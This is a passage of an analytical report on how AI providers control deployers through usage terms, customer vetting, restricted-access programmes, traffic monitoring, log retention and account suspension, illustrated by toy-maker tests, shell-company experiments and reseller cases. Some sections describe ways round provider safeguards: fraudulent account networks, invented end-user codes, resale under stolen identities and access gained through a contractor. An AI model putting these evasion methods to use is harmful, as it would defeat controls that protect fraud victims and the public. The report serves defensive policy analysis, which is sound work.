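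| Deployer's indemnity | Claims over forbidden use, the deployer's applications or its content | Claims over forbidden use or the deployer's inputs |

Suspension is much more useful than termination against fraud. If the provider had to give 30 days' notice before acting, the letter-writing company could send false invoices for another month. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that someone is breaking the rules to suspend access, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. OpenAI can ask a deployer to suspend a single end user's account, and can suspend it itself if the deployer is slow, so honest users would keep their access. This presumably works only for accounts on OpenAI's own systems, not for people who use the model through another company's product.

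OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, but it may keep abusive content. If it has suspended or terminated the customer, it may also share information about that content when reasonably necessary to protect others. It could therefore preserve the false invoices and warn the businesses that received them.

The contracts give providers weaker rights to inspect their customers. OpenAI's customers can get its security audit reports once a year, but the main terms do not give OpenAI a matching right to audit them. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's right to information. Anthropic could ask the letter-writing company how it screens its own users, and the company would breach the contract by refusing to answer a reasonable request, though it could still lie.

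An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim. If victims of the invoice fraud sued Anthropic, the letter-writing company would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, even if it far exceeded the usual liability cap of a year's fees. This may make a solvent deployer more careful, but a fraudster will probably have disappeared or have no money. If a regulator holds the provider liable, an indemnity also can't shift that liability to the deployer. ConductAtlas quotes a term that makes OpenAI's customers solely responsible for ensuring that their use complies with sanctions law, but OpenAI could still owe a penalty for serving a sanctioned customer.

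OpenAI's *Service Terms* give honest deployers a more direct incentive to use its safety features. OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features.

### What has changed since 2024

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. He coded them line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. All 30 developers banned illegal content, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI listed 46, and the Chinese company 01.ai listed 11.

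Developers that released their models' weights prohibited slightly more uses on average (24.5) than those that did not (20). Klyman suggests this is partly because many of the developers that release weights reuse standard licenses, and partly because developers have less to lose by forbidding a use if they can't enforce the ban. The length of a usage policy is therefore a poor measure of how hard a provider is trying to restrain deployers.

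Google's 2024 policy banned tracking people without their consent and restricted legal and financial advice. OpenAI and Anthropic banned political campaigning at the time, but Google and Meta did not. Meta put its 44 prohibitions in the license for Llama 2, a model with downloadable weights, but had few means of detecting misuse. The license also required users to indemnify Meta against any claim arising from their use or distribution of the model.

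The policies of the Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek were nearly identical. Both banned content that subverts state power or damages the honor of the state, in wording taken from government requirements. Chinese rules from 2023 also require providers to act against users' illegal activities, for example by warning users, limiting functions or ending service. A provider that ignores such activity may therefore be breaking the law itself.

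According to OpenAI's list of changes, which starts in 2021, developers had to submit their applications for approval until October 2022. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. In January 2024, according to Klyman, it reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses.

The November 2026 policy requires prior approval for customers in national security, law enforcement or intelligence, and for intermediaries that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly. The letter-writing company needs no approval because its users only receive letters, but a website that lets anyone send any request to the model does need it. Requiring approval for intermediaries is sensible because they can hide many unknown users behind one account.

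OpenAI has also made it easier to suspend customers. Its 2023 *Business Terms* allowed suspension for a policy breach alone only if the breach was repeated or material, but by 2025 any breach was enough. Older Anthropic terms for customers on Amazon's cloud required them to use "reasonable efforts" to make their end users comply. Anthropic's main commercial terms now require end users to comply, so a deployer can't defend itself by showing that it tried to make them. But broader powers also make it harder for a provider to justify doing nothing.

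### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that many of these restrictions are enforceable. They argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect model weights and outputs, so a provider may have nothing to license. The provider could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A court might therefore not let a provider use a contract to control material that copyright doesn't protect. They found that providers had suspended accounts but had never sued for damages or a court order over a breach of these terms.

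Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are even less likely to be enforceable than bans on harmful uses. They accept that unenforceable terms would leave providers with fewer ways to stop misuse, but they would rather legislatures than private companies decide which uses are bad. They also worry that broad terms discourage legitimate research.

Anthropic also applies its policy to end users of products built on Claude, but many have never seen it, and a contract does not ordinarily bind someone who has not agreed to it. The provider therefore usually has to act through the deployer. Klyman adds that some users are in a poor position to take on the responsibility the policies give them. A ban on self-harm content may deter someone who wants to spread it, but it is unlikely to deter a person in crisis who asks the model for help.

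These arguments matter most once the model or its output has left the provider's control, as with downloadable weights. A provider that serves its model through an API can cut off a customer without going to court, and the suspension clauses in its contract are meant to let it do so without owing damages.

Terms also give deployers notice of what is prohibited. A deployer that agreed to a ban on phishing can't plausibly claim it thought phishing was allowed, and continuing after a warning is evidence of intent. Klyman expects most businesses to comply because they want to avoid legal risk, even if the provider never enforces its terms. But terms only give notice if deployers can understand them. In its August 2025 *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement because their exceptions had sometimes made it difficult to tell which uses were allowed.

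Contract terms probably restrain honest companies. They also let a provider remove dishonest companies it has already found, but they don't help it find them. Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, so outsiders can see little more than the rules themselves.

### Facebook's ticked box

The US government has brought a major case against a company that relied on terms to control outside developers. Facebook let developers build apps that collected data about the people who installed them and, for years, about those people's friends. Its platform policies limited what developers could do with the data. In July 2019 the government sued, alleging that Facebook had violated a 2012 FTC order whose requirements included maintaining a reasonable privacy program.

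According to the complaint, Facebook did not vet developers before giving them access, but had them tick a box to accept its policies. It then allegedly enforced those policies inconsistently, and developers that brought in revenue could expect milder treatment. Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting the allegations and accepted a new order with stricter oversight of developers.

The Facebook case is not a binding precedent for AI providers. No court decided whether the allegations were true, and the duty to have a reasonable program came from an order that binds only Facebook. The complaint also covered other conduct, including misleading privacy settings, so nobody can say how much of the $5 billion was for the failures with developers.

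It is still the best available guide to how a regulator might attack a provider that relies on its terms. A deployer can open many API accounts by accepting terms and entering payment details, much as Facebook's developers got access. The allegation about revenue is probably the most dangerous, because it uses the company's own enforcement record as evidence against it. What Cox's employees wrote about revenue created the same problem for Cox.

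A provider may have good reasons to treat a large customer differently. Suppose it suspends a $50-a-month account on the day it finds a phishing email, but gives a $5-million-a-year customer seven days to find the person responsible. Suspending the large account could cut off thousands of innocent end users who depend on the service. That explanation is reasonable if the provider wrote it down at the time and would also give seven days to a hospital with a small account, but it is much less convincing if the sales department asked for the delay.

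### When the customer is a government

Contractual limits are hardest to impose on a customer more powerful than the provider. A provider normally threatens to cut off a customer that won't accept its terms, but that threat did not win Anthropic the terms it wanted from the Pentagon in early 2026. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (The Intercept, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the talks collapsed because it could not get bans on autonomous weapons and domestic spying into the contract. President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

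OpenAI then announced its own deal with the department. After criticism, it published additional language on March 2 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new language rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI decides which safeguards they have, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI says it can use its own classifiers to verify that the department respects the limits.

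If these controls work as OpenAI describes, they are better evidence of restraint than the contract language, because they don't depend on the customer reporting its own violations. The Intercept objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the agreement, leaving the public to trust the company and the government.

The dispute is partly about who should decide how governments use AI. OpenAI argues in its principles for national security work that accountable democratic institutions should decide, not a small group of people. An elected government has a much better claim to make defense policy than a software company. But surveillance is often secret, so voters and courts may not learn of an abuse for years, and a provider's refusal to take part is one of the few checks that can operate sooner.

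A government can remove a provider's contractual protections without a public dispute, as the contracts used by civilian agencies show. On April 30, 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement. An agency using it still promises to follow OpenAI's policies, but OpenAI can no longer suspend the agency merely for breaking them. It can do so only when the law or a security emergency requires it. OpenAI must also keep providing the service during a dispute, and the customer's indemnity has been removed. If the order form conflicts with the usage policy, the order form prevails. The Department of War negotiated its own language, so its contract may be stricter or looser.

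OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept limits on government use in their November 2026 policies. OpenAI forbids mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgment in decisions about the use of force. Anthropic still bans weapons development and tracking people without their consent, but it may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. OpenAI can also grant case-by-case exceptions, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that permissions in existing agreements continue to apply. A published usage policy therefore doesn't reliably show what a particular government customer may do. To establish that, an investigator would need the signed contract, any exceptions the provider granted, and its reasons for granting them.

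## Customer vetting and access tiers

Before accepting a customer, a provider can find out who the customer is and how it plans to use the model. The provider can also reserve the most dangerous capabilities for customers it has examined closely. Most providers ask new deployers very little, and experience in another industry suggests that asking more helps only if somebody checks the answers.

### From a credit card to an approved partner

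Suppose the letter-writing company applies for API access with an email address and a credit card number, and ticks a box to accept the terms. The card gives the provider a billing name and lets it notice later if two accounts use the same card, but it doesn't show that the applicant owns the card.

The provider may then check identity by asking a person for a government ID, or a company for its registration papers and the names of its owners. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government ID before they could use some of its more advanced models, and it let each ID verify only one organization every 90 days. The limit is sensible because it slows down a banned customer trying to return under a new company name. Still, the provider mostly learns from an identity check whom to pursue after misuse, and learns very little about what the applicant plans to do.

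Questions about intended use address misuse more directly. If a company says that it writes letters for landlords and accountants, the provider can compare that with the company's website, and later with its traffic. If the account then starts producing malware, that use is clearly outside what was agreed.

The provider should also screen the company, its owners and its country against government lists. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to the two models, and on June 12 Anthropic announced that it had disabled them for all customers. A provider may know that its customer is a Delaware company without knowing the citizenship of the customer's programmers, let alone of the people who use the finished product. Anthropic offers both models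 again, but Greenberg Traurig thinks developers and their customers must now consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

Most deployers never go beyond this level. A deployer that wants a restricted capability, such as advanced help finding software flaws, needs separate approval, and the provider can then ask about the deployer's security and who will use the model.

### Fifteen minutes to a talking teddy bear

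In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, which tested how providers treat a new customer that makes toys. Its researchers signed up for developer access with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They made no effort to hide their business. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they called themselves "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

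Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of the five providers asked PIRG's testers only for basic information, such as an email address and a card number. Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

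Accepting PIRG did not necessarily break OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, since both allow products for children on certain conditions. But the speed suggests that on those three platforms no employee reviewed the application before the customer could start building. Google's position is more awkward because it forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use its Gemini models. Some of those toymakers may not have read the terms. If Google had asked at sign-up whether the product was for minors, it could have turned away those who answered truthfully.

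OpenAI replied that its policies apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers (automated systems that sort text by content) to help prevent harm to minors. A provider may reasonably monitor what customers do instead of questioning them beforehand, but a request about where to find matches looks the same whether it comes from a camper or a five-year-old talking to a toy bear. If OpenAI knew that the account belonged to a toymaker, it could apply a stricter filter. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. OpenAI could compile such a list with very little effort.

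PIRG also found that a provider may not know which toys contain its models. OpenAI cut off the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025. In March, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have been lying, or it may have regained access under another name. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with another toymaker, Alilo, and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. That would not rule out access through an intermediary.

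A year later Alilo's toy was still unsafe. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven chatbot toys that November. Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, and a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. FoloToy's bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in long chats. If a provider had asked Alilo and FoloToy about their plans at sign-up, their answers might well have been equally reassuring.

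In December 2026 Amazon took on some of the vetting by pulling many AI toys from its store and introducing strict checks for new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). A retailer can examine the toy, which a provider normally doesn't see. But child-safety groups had found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A seller willing to misdescribe a product to a retailer could easily tell a provider that it was for adults.

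### What sellers of shell companies asked

PIRG tested five providers with one fictitious customer, so it could not measure whether a riskier customer would have faced harder questions. Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured this in a different industry in *Global Shell Games*. They wrote to firms that set up shell companies, which are companies with no real business. Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding property, but criminals can hide behind one if nobody knows who controls it. International standards therefore require that authorities be able to find the real owner. In practice, they can do this only if the firm that set up the company collected proof of identity.

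The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to limit his taxes and liability and keep his business confidential, and most asked which identity documents they would need. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second version, he came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidelines treat as a warning sign. Other versions mentioned the rules, threatened penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so any systematic difference in the replies came from the emails and not from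 the kinds of firms that received them.

Of the firms in the international sample that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. In a separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for notarized documents.

| Fictitious customer | Inquiries | No ID required | Some ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
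| Low risk (control) | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Mentions rules and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |

A customer who looked corrupt, like one who looked harmless, would have had to approach about 11 firms to find one willing to sell him an untraceable company. A customer who looked like a terrorist would have had to approach 18 or 19.

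The firms' silence is harder to interpret. Findley and colleagues argue that most of it had nothing to do with caution. They asked the firms that had ignored every earlier email only whether they were still in business, and 91% of the international firms ignored that too. But emails from the suspicious customers went unanswered more often than the control emails, by about 9 percentage points for corruption and 13 for terrorism. Because the assignment was random, the suspicious details probably caused most of that difference. So some firms did screen customers by not answering them. An automated sign-up lacks even this protection, because no employee reads the application and might become uneasy about it.

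The researchers found it particularly worrying that apparently corrupt customers were asked for certified ID less often, but this result also comes mostly from firms not replying. Among the firms that replied, 34% demanded certified ID from the control profile and 33% from the corruption profile. The remaining problem is that firms barely adjusted their demands to the risk.

Telling firms about the international rule made little difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem. In the American sample, mentioning that the tax authorities enforced disclosure cut the share of inquiries that produced an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. Offering extra money lowered the share of firms that demanded certified ID but did not significantly increase offers without any ID. An AI provider could be similarly tempted to relax its checks when a large customer finds the questions inconvenient.

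The differences between countries are more encouraging for supporters of stricter checks. A customer would have needed to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and likewise found that firms in rich countries complied less. In several countries that license and regulate these firms, almost all of them asked for identity documents. A large AI company has the resources to do the same, since firms in poorer countries already do.

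But the comparison with AI has limits. A firm that sets up companies may charge each customer hundreds or thousands of dollars, while some API customers spend only five dollars. International standards call for these firms to identify their customers, but no comparable general standard covers API accounts. The researchers also recorded only which documents the firms requested and never submitted any, so the experiment did not test how many firms would have noticed a forgery.

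*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after governments had tightened the rules. The share of inquiries that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so these changes may not mean much, but they make a large improvement seem unlikely.

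During the same decade, several governments set up public registers in which companies had to name their real owners but did not have to provide proof. One entry in the British register was for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A provider that asks customers about intended use but doesn't read their answers will collect similarly unreliable information.

A provider could run such an experiment on its own sign-up process by hiring testers, randomly assigning them harmless or suspicious stories to apply with, and comparing the acceptance rates. If the rates were the same, its vetting would be adding delay without reducing risk.

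### Who gets the restricted models

Providers examine customers much more closely when a model could do exceptional harm. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it had not released because it feared large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026). The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, lets the companies use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them.

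Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join, from more than 15 countries and from industries including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

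Partners with so much to protect are a sensible choice, because they benefit most from the model and would suffer badly if they misused it. But an important company can still have dishonest employees, or employees whose credentials are stolen.

The reported failure in Project Glasswing had a different cause. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg's reporting, said the group succeeded partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks.

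Even perfect vetting of the 50 partners would not have kept these people out, because they did not come in as customers. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Unfamiliar use should be much easier to spot among about 50 approved partners than among thousands of ordinary API accounts. The incident suggests that a provider should vet suppliers who can reach a restricted model as carefully as it vets customers, and compare actual users with the approved list every day.

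OpenAI has taken a broader approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it began as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could apply by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Approved users face fewer automatic blocks on defensive security work, though OpenAI's usage policy still applies to them. This helps independent researchers who would not qualify for Project Glasswing. But an identity check is weaker evidence of good intentions than a record of protecting a power grid.

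Anthropic also planned to widen its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organizations these capabilities for specific defensive tasks. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after the June expansion, and a provider could not give that many more users the same individual attention. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The main benefit of restricting access may therefore be the head start it gives defenders.

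Biology raises the same problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask similar questions about a virus. Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, has allowed the company to give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic first had to show that other controls would give equivalent assurance. Its examples were vetting, secure access, monitoring, retained logs and a plan for responding to incidents. Only vetting concerns who the customer is, and the other controls are useful because even a reputable university may leave a password on a shared computer.

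### Resellers and false accounts

A customer that a provider has refused may still be able to buy access from someone else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer discounted access to leading models without geographical restrictions. It attributes the market partly to providers' limits on where they sell and partly to prices that many students and individual researchers can't afford.

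One such network serves developers in mainland China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, summarizing a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, says that some developers there can reportedly buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the usual price. Some of the middlemen resell access using other people's identities, so the provider may have verified a real person who has no connection to whoever sends the requests. Rechecking that person's passport would not reveal the problem, but a change in the account's activity might.

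A reseller can also spread its customers over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not stand out by itself. Anthropic said that one network of resellers had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests made to collect training data with ordinary customers' requests.

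These figures come from the provider and cover only the accounts it caught, so they don't measure what share of false applicants get through. They do show that tens of thousands of false accounts passed whatever checks Anthropic applied at the time. They also show the weakness of judging applications one at a time. A reviewer who sees only one account might reasonably approve it, because they can't compare all 24,000 for shared payment details or similar timing.

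A provider can require approved resellers to identify their customers and close the accounts of undisclosed resellers. It will have more difficulty with buyers who don't know they are using an unofficial service, since they have done nothing they would think to hide.

### What stricter checks would cost

Stricter vetting turns away honest businesses even when it works. Suppose 10,000 deployers apply in a month and 1% of them are criminals. A check that stops half of the criminals but wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants will keep out 50 criminals and 198 honest businesses, or about four honest businesses for every criminal. That might be an excellent tradeoff for a model that can attack a power grid, but it is a poor one for a model that writes letters, particularly if the provider could catch most of the same criminals by monitoring their traffic in the first week.

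The rejected businesses would mostly be small. A bank's lawyers can produce ownership records the same day, but a two-person start-up may have no office, no trading history and no money to wait three weeks for approval. Some applicants live in countries whose documents the provider doesn't accept. If honest applicants turn to unofficial resellers instead, the provider can no longer monitor them and strengthens the market it was trying to suppress.

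Identity checks also leave the provider holding copies of passports and ownership papers, which are a target for thieves. A provider can reduce this risk by recording the result and date of each check and deleting the copies as soon as the law allows. It could not then re-examine a passport if someone later claimed it was forged. That seems acceptable for ordinary customers, but the provider has more reason to keep the copies when a customer has access to a model that could help make a weapon.

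Restricting access can also affect competition. The Project Glasswing partners could search their code with a model that other firms could not buy, and a small security company left out of the program might have to compete with them for the same clients. A provider might reject a customer because it sells a rival product, and call the decision a safety measure. Published criteria, a written reason for each refusal, and an appeal to someone outside the sales department would make that harder, though the provider would still have to judge whose software is important enough.

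A provider's checks should depend on what the customer wants. Every provider could ask new deployers what they are building and whether children will use it, because asking takes a minute and the answer can determine which safeguards apply. Sanctions law makes it prudent to screen every customer, but the provider could reserve further identity and ownership checks for those that want large volumes or resale rights. A provider that offers advanced hacking or biological capabilities after checking only a credit card would find it very hard to defend that as reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that closer checks are practical.

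Approval should also expire. The letter-writing company might be honest when it is approved but later change owners or add a feature that ranks job applicants. A provider could ask it to confirm its details once a year, and whenever it requests a more capable model or its use suddenly grows. Truthful deployers will find these questions easy to answer, and asking them again may reveal inconsistencies in a false account.

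## Usage monitoring and suspension of accounts

A provider learns during vetting what a customer says it will do, but it has to look at the traffic to learn what the customer actually does. When the letter-writing company asks for its first false invoice, the request looks like thousands of honest ones. The provider has several later chances to notice the fraud, but only if it has kept the right information and somebody acts on it.

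### From a request to a suspicious account

Each request carries the deployer's API key, so the provider knows which account to bill. The provider also counts how much text the model reads and writes. Ansari found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS all do this. The counts can show that an account has grown overnight from 200 letters a day to 20,000, but they don't include the contents of the letters. A company that had just signed a big client would show the same growth, so a jump in volume is only a reason to examine the content.

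A classifier usually examines traffic first, and Ansari describes four arrangements. Anthropic filters on its own servers and notifies the deployer's software when it refuses a request. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that a deployer can call before or after generating text. AWS sells a filter whose categories and thresholds the customer sets. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but they cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. None of the four adjustable categories covers fraud, so those filters would probably not block a false invoice.

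A single false invoice, such as a $480 bill for repairing a boiler, may contain nothing suspicious. The fraud becomes obvious when someone compares 4,000 invoices from 900 supposed companies and sees that they all direct payment to the same bank account. A provider therefore needs to review accounts as well as individual requests. It should also allow for an account's size, because if a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an honest deployer that sends 10,000 requests a day will collect about ten flags daily.

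The provider then has to work out whether the deployer or one of its users is responsible. A deployer can label each request with a code for the end user who made it, usually scrambled so that the provider doesn't learn the person's name. If 5,000 people use the letter-writing service and one of them writes phishing emails, the code lets the provider group that person's requests and ask the deployer to ban them. Without the code, the provider may have to choose between tolerating the phishing and cutting off all 5,000 users.

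These codes are reliable only if the deployer assigns them honestly. A fraudulent company could invent a new code for every invoice, so that each invoice seemed to come from a different person who had done nothing unusual. The provider should therefore also look at the whole account, particularly if thousands of its supposed users appear only once each.

### How long the evidence lasts

An investigator can read old requests only if the host kept them. Google's retention periods below come from documentation that Ansari saved in May 2026.

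| Host | Retention for abuse monitoring | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days by default | Content from customers with an approved exemption |
| Google Cloud | 90 days as standard; 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Fable and Mythos | By default, prompts to ordinary services from customers with a master agreement |
| Amazon Bedrock | Up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 | Unflagged traffic to most OpenAI models |

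These periods are short compared with the time it can take to discover a fraud. A business might pay a false invoice in January and notice only when its accountant checks the books 75 days later. By then OpenAI would normally have deleted the prompt used to write it, unless it had already identified the content as abusive. Google might still have the prompt for another 15 days, if it had logged it. The provider would probably still have billing records of heavy use in January, but no record of what the account was used to write.

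Besides zero data retention, OpenAI approves a narrower exemption that keeps customers' content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but lets the API store responses for other purposes. A classifier can still work under either arrangement, because it only needs access to a request during processing. But the provider can no longer review past requests, which it needs to do when a pattern emerges slowly or a victim complains late. Since OpenAI has to approve the exemption, it can first ask how the customer will detect misuse by its own users. Approving the exemption without asking would be hard to defend if the customer resold access to strangers.

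A provider can see even less of a deployer's usage when a cloud company hosts the model. Because Microsoft does not share prompts with OpenAI, a deployer that OpenAI had banned might buy the same model from Microsoft without appearing in OpenAI's logs. Microsoft could refuse the deployer if the two companies compared lists of banned customers, though privacy law might limit what they could share.

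The customer sometimes has the best record of how its account was used. Google Cloud can log requests and responses for other companies' models in a database that belongs to the customer, if the customer uses a regional connection to the service. If a thief stole the letter-writing company's key, such a log could help the company prove when the strange requests began, though a company committing the fraud itself would presumably leave the log off.

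### Ninety right alerts and 999 wrong ones

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which are used to misuse the model, and its detector flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 accounts correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alerts will be correct.

Suspending every flagged account automatically would cut off eleven honest customers for each guilty one. Having people investigate every flagged account would be fairer but expensive. At 20 minutes per account, it would take 363 hours, or a week's work for about nine full-time employees, and 20 minutes would probably not be enough for an account with a million requests.

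Human review can make suspensions much more accurate. If reviewers correctly identify 90% of the misusers among the flagged accounts and wrongly confirm 2% of the honest ones, the provider will suspend 81 misusers and about 20 innocent customers. About 80% of suspensions are then correct, but reviewers will have cleared nine misusers in addition to the ten the detector missed. These figures assume that reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the detector. If both flag the same medical slang, for example, review will correct far fewer of the detector's errors.

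Complaints make the detector's alerts more reliable because misuse is more common among accounts that somebody has complained about. If 50 of 1,000 such accounts are misusing the model, the same detector will flag 45 of those 50 and about ten of the others, so more than 80% of its alerts will be correct. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automated detection and user reports for the services that the law covers. Providers are less likely to receive complaints about API products because a shopkeeper who receives a false invoice, for example, doesn't know which company's model wrote it and may not suspect that a model did.

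The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the harm and on how the provider responds to an alarm. A provider could reasonably investigate 100 accounts to find one that was trying to make a biological weapon, but it would be unreasonable to suspend 100 accounts to find one that was writing fake restaurant reviews. The provider can use the same detector for both if it responds differently to each. For example, it could hold a dangerous request for human review but allow the restaurant reviews until someone has checked the account.

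### Warning, suspension and appeal

An investigator can compare the flagged requests with what the deployer promised at sign-up, what its website offers and what standing instructions it gives the model. The comparison often helps distinguish a careless company from a criminal one. If the letter-writing company forgot to limit new users, a warning lets it fix the problem without interrupting service to everyone else. If it is committing the fraud itself, a warning gives it time to open another account, so the provider should suspend its account before notifying it, and save the relevant requests before the retention period runs out.

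Slowing an account down is milder than suspending it. Ansari found that Anthropic's documented procedure is to throttle an account's access first, then suspend the account, then terminate it. Anthropic also limits every account's requests per minute, to 50 in its lowest tier and 4,000 in a higher one. If one short request produces one invoice, a new account could still make 3,000 an hour, and an account in the higher tier could make 240,000. A speed limit may keep the fraud from growing while somebody investigates, but otherwise it does little good.

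A wrongly suspended customer needs a quick way to reach someone who can reverse the decision. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells users to log in to claude.ai with the banned account and fill out a form for its Safeguards team to review. That seems adequate for personal use. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, however, describes recent reports of whole companies losing access. A hospital in that position would want an answer within hours, but Anthropic promises only to reply as soon as it can. A provider could give such customers an emergency contact and let them keep using the model at a low volume while it reviews the case.

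Sometimes the provider also has to report to an outside organization. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organization that receives reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking.

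Hash matching is reliable because someone has already established that the original image is illegal. A provider can't detect false invoices this way, since a model can word each one differently and an innocent invoice may look almost identical. The provider also has to decide whom to tell, and the most useful choice may be the bank that holds the account named on the invoices, because it can stop the money from leaving.

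### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Earlier figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeals figures for late 2025 come secondhand from *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
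|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
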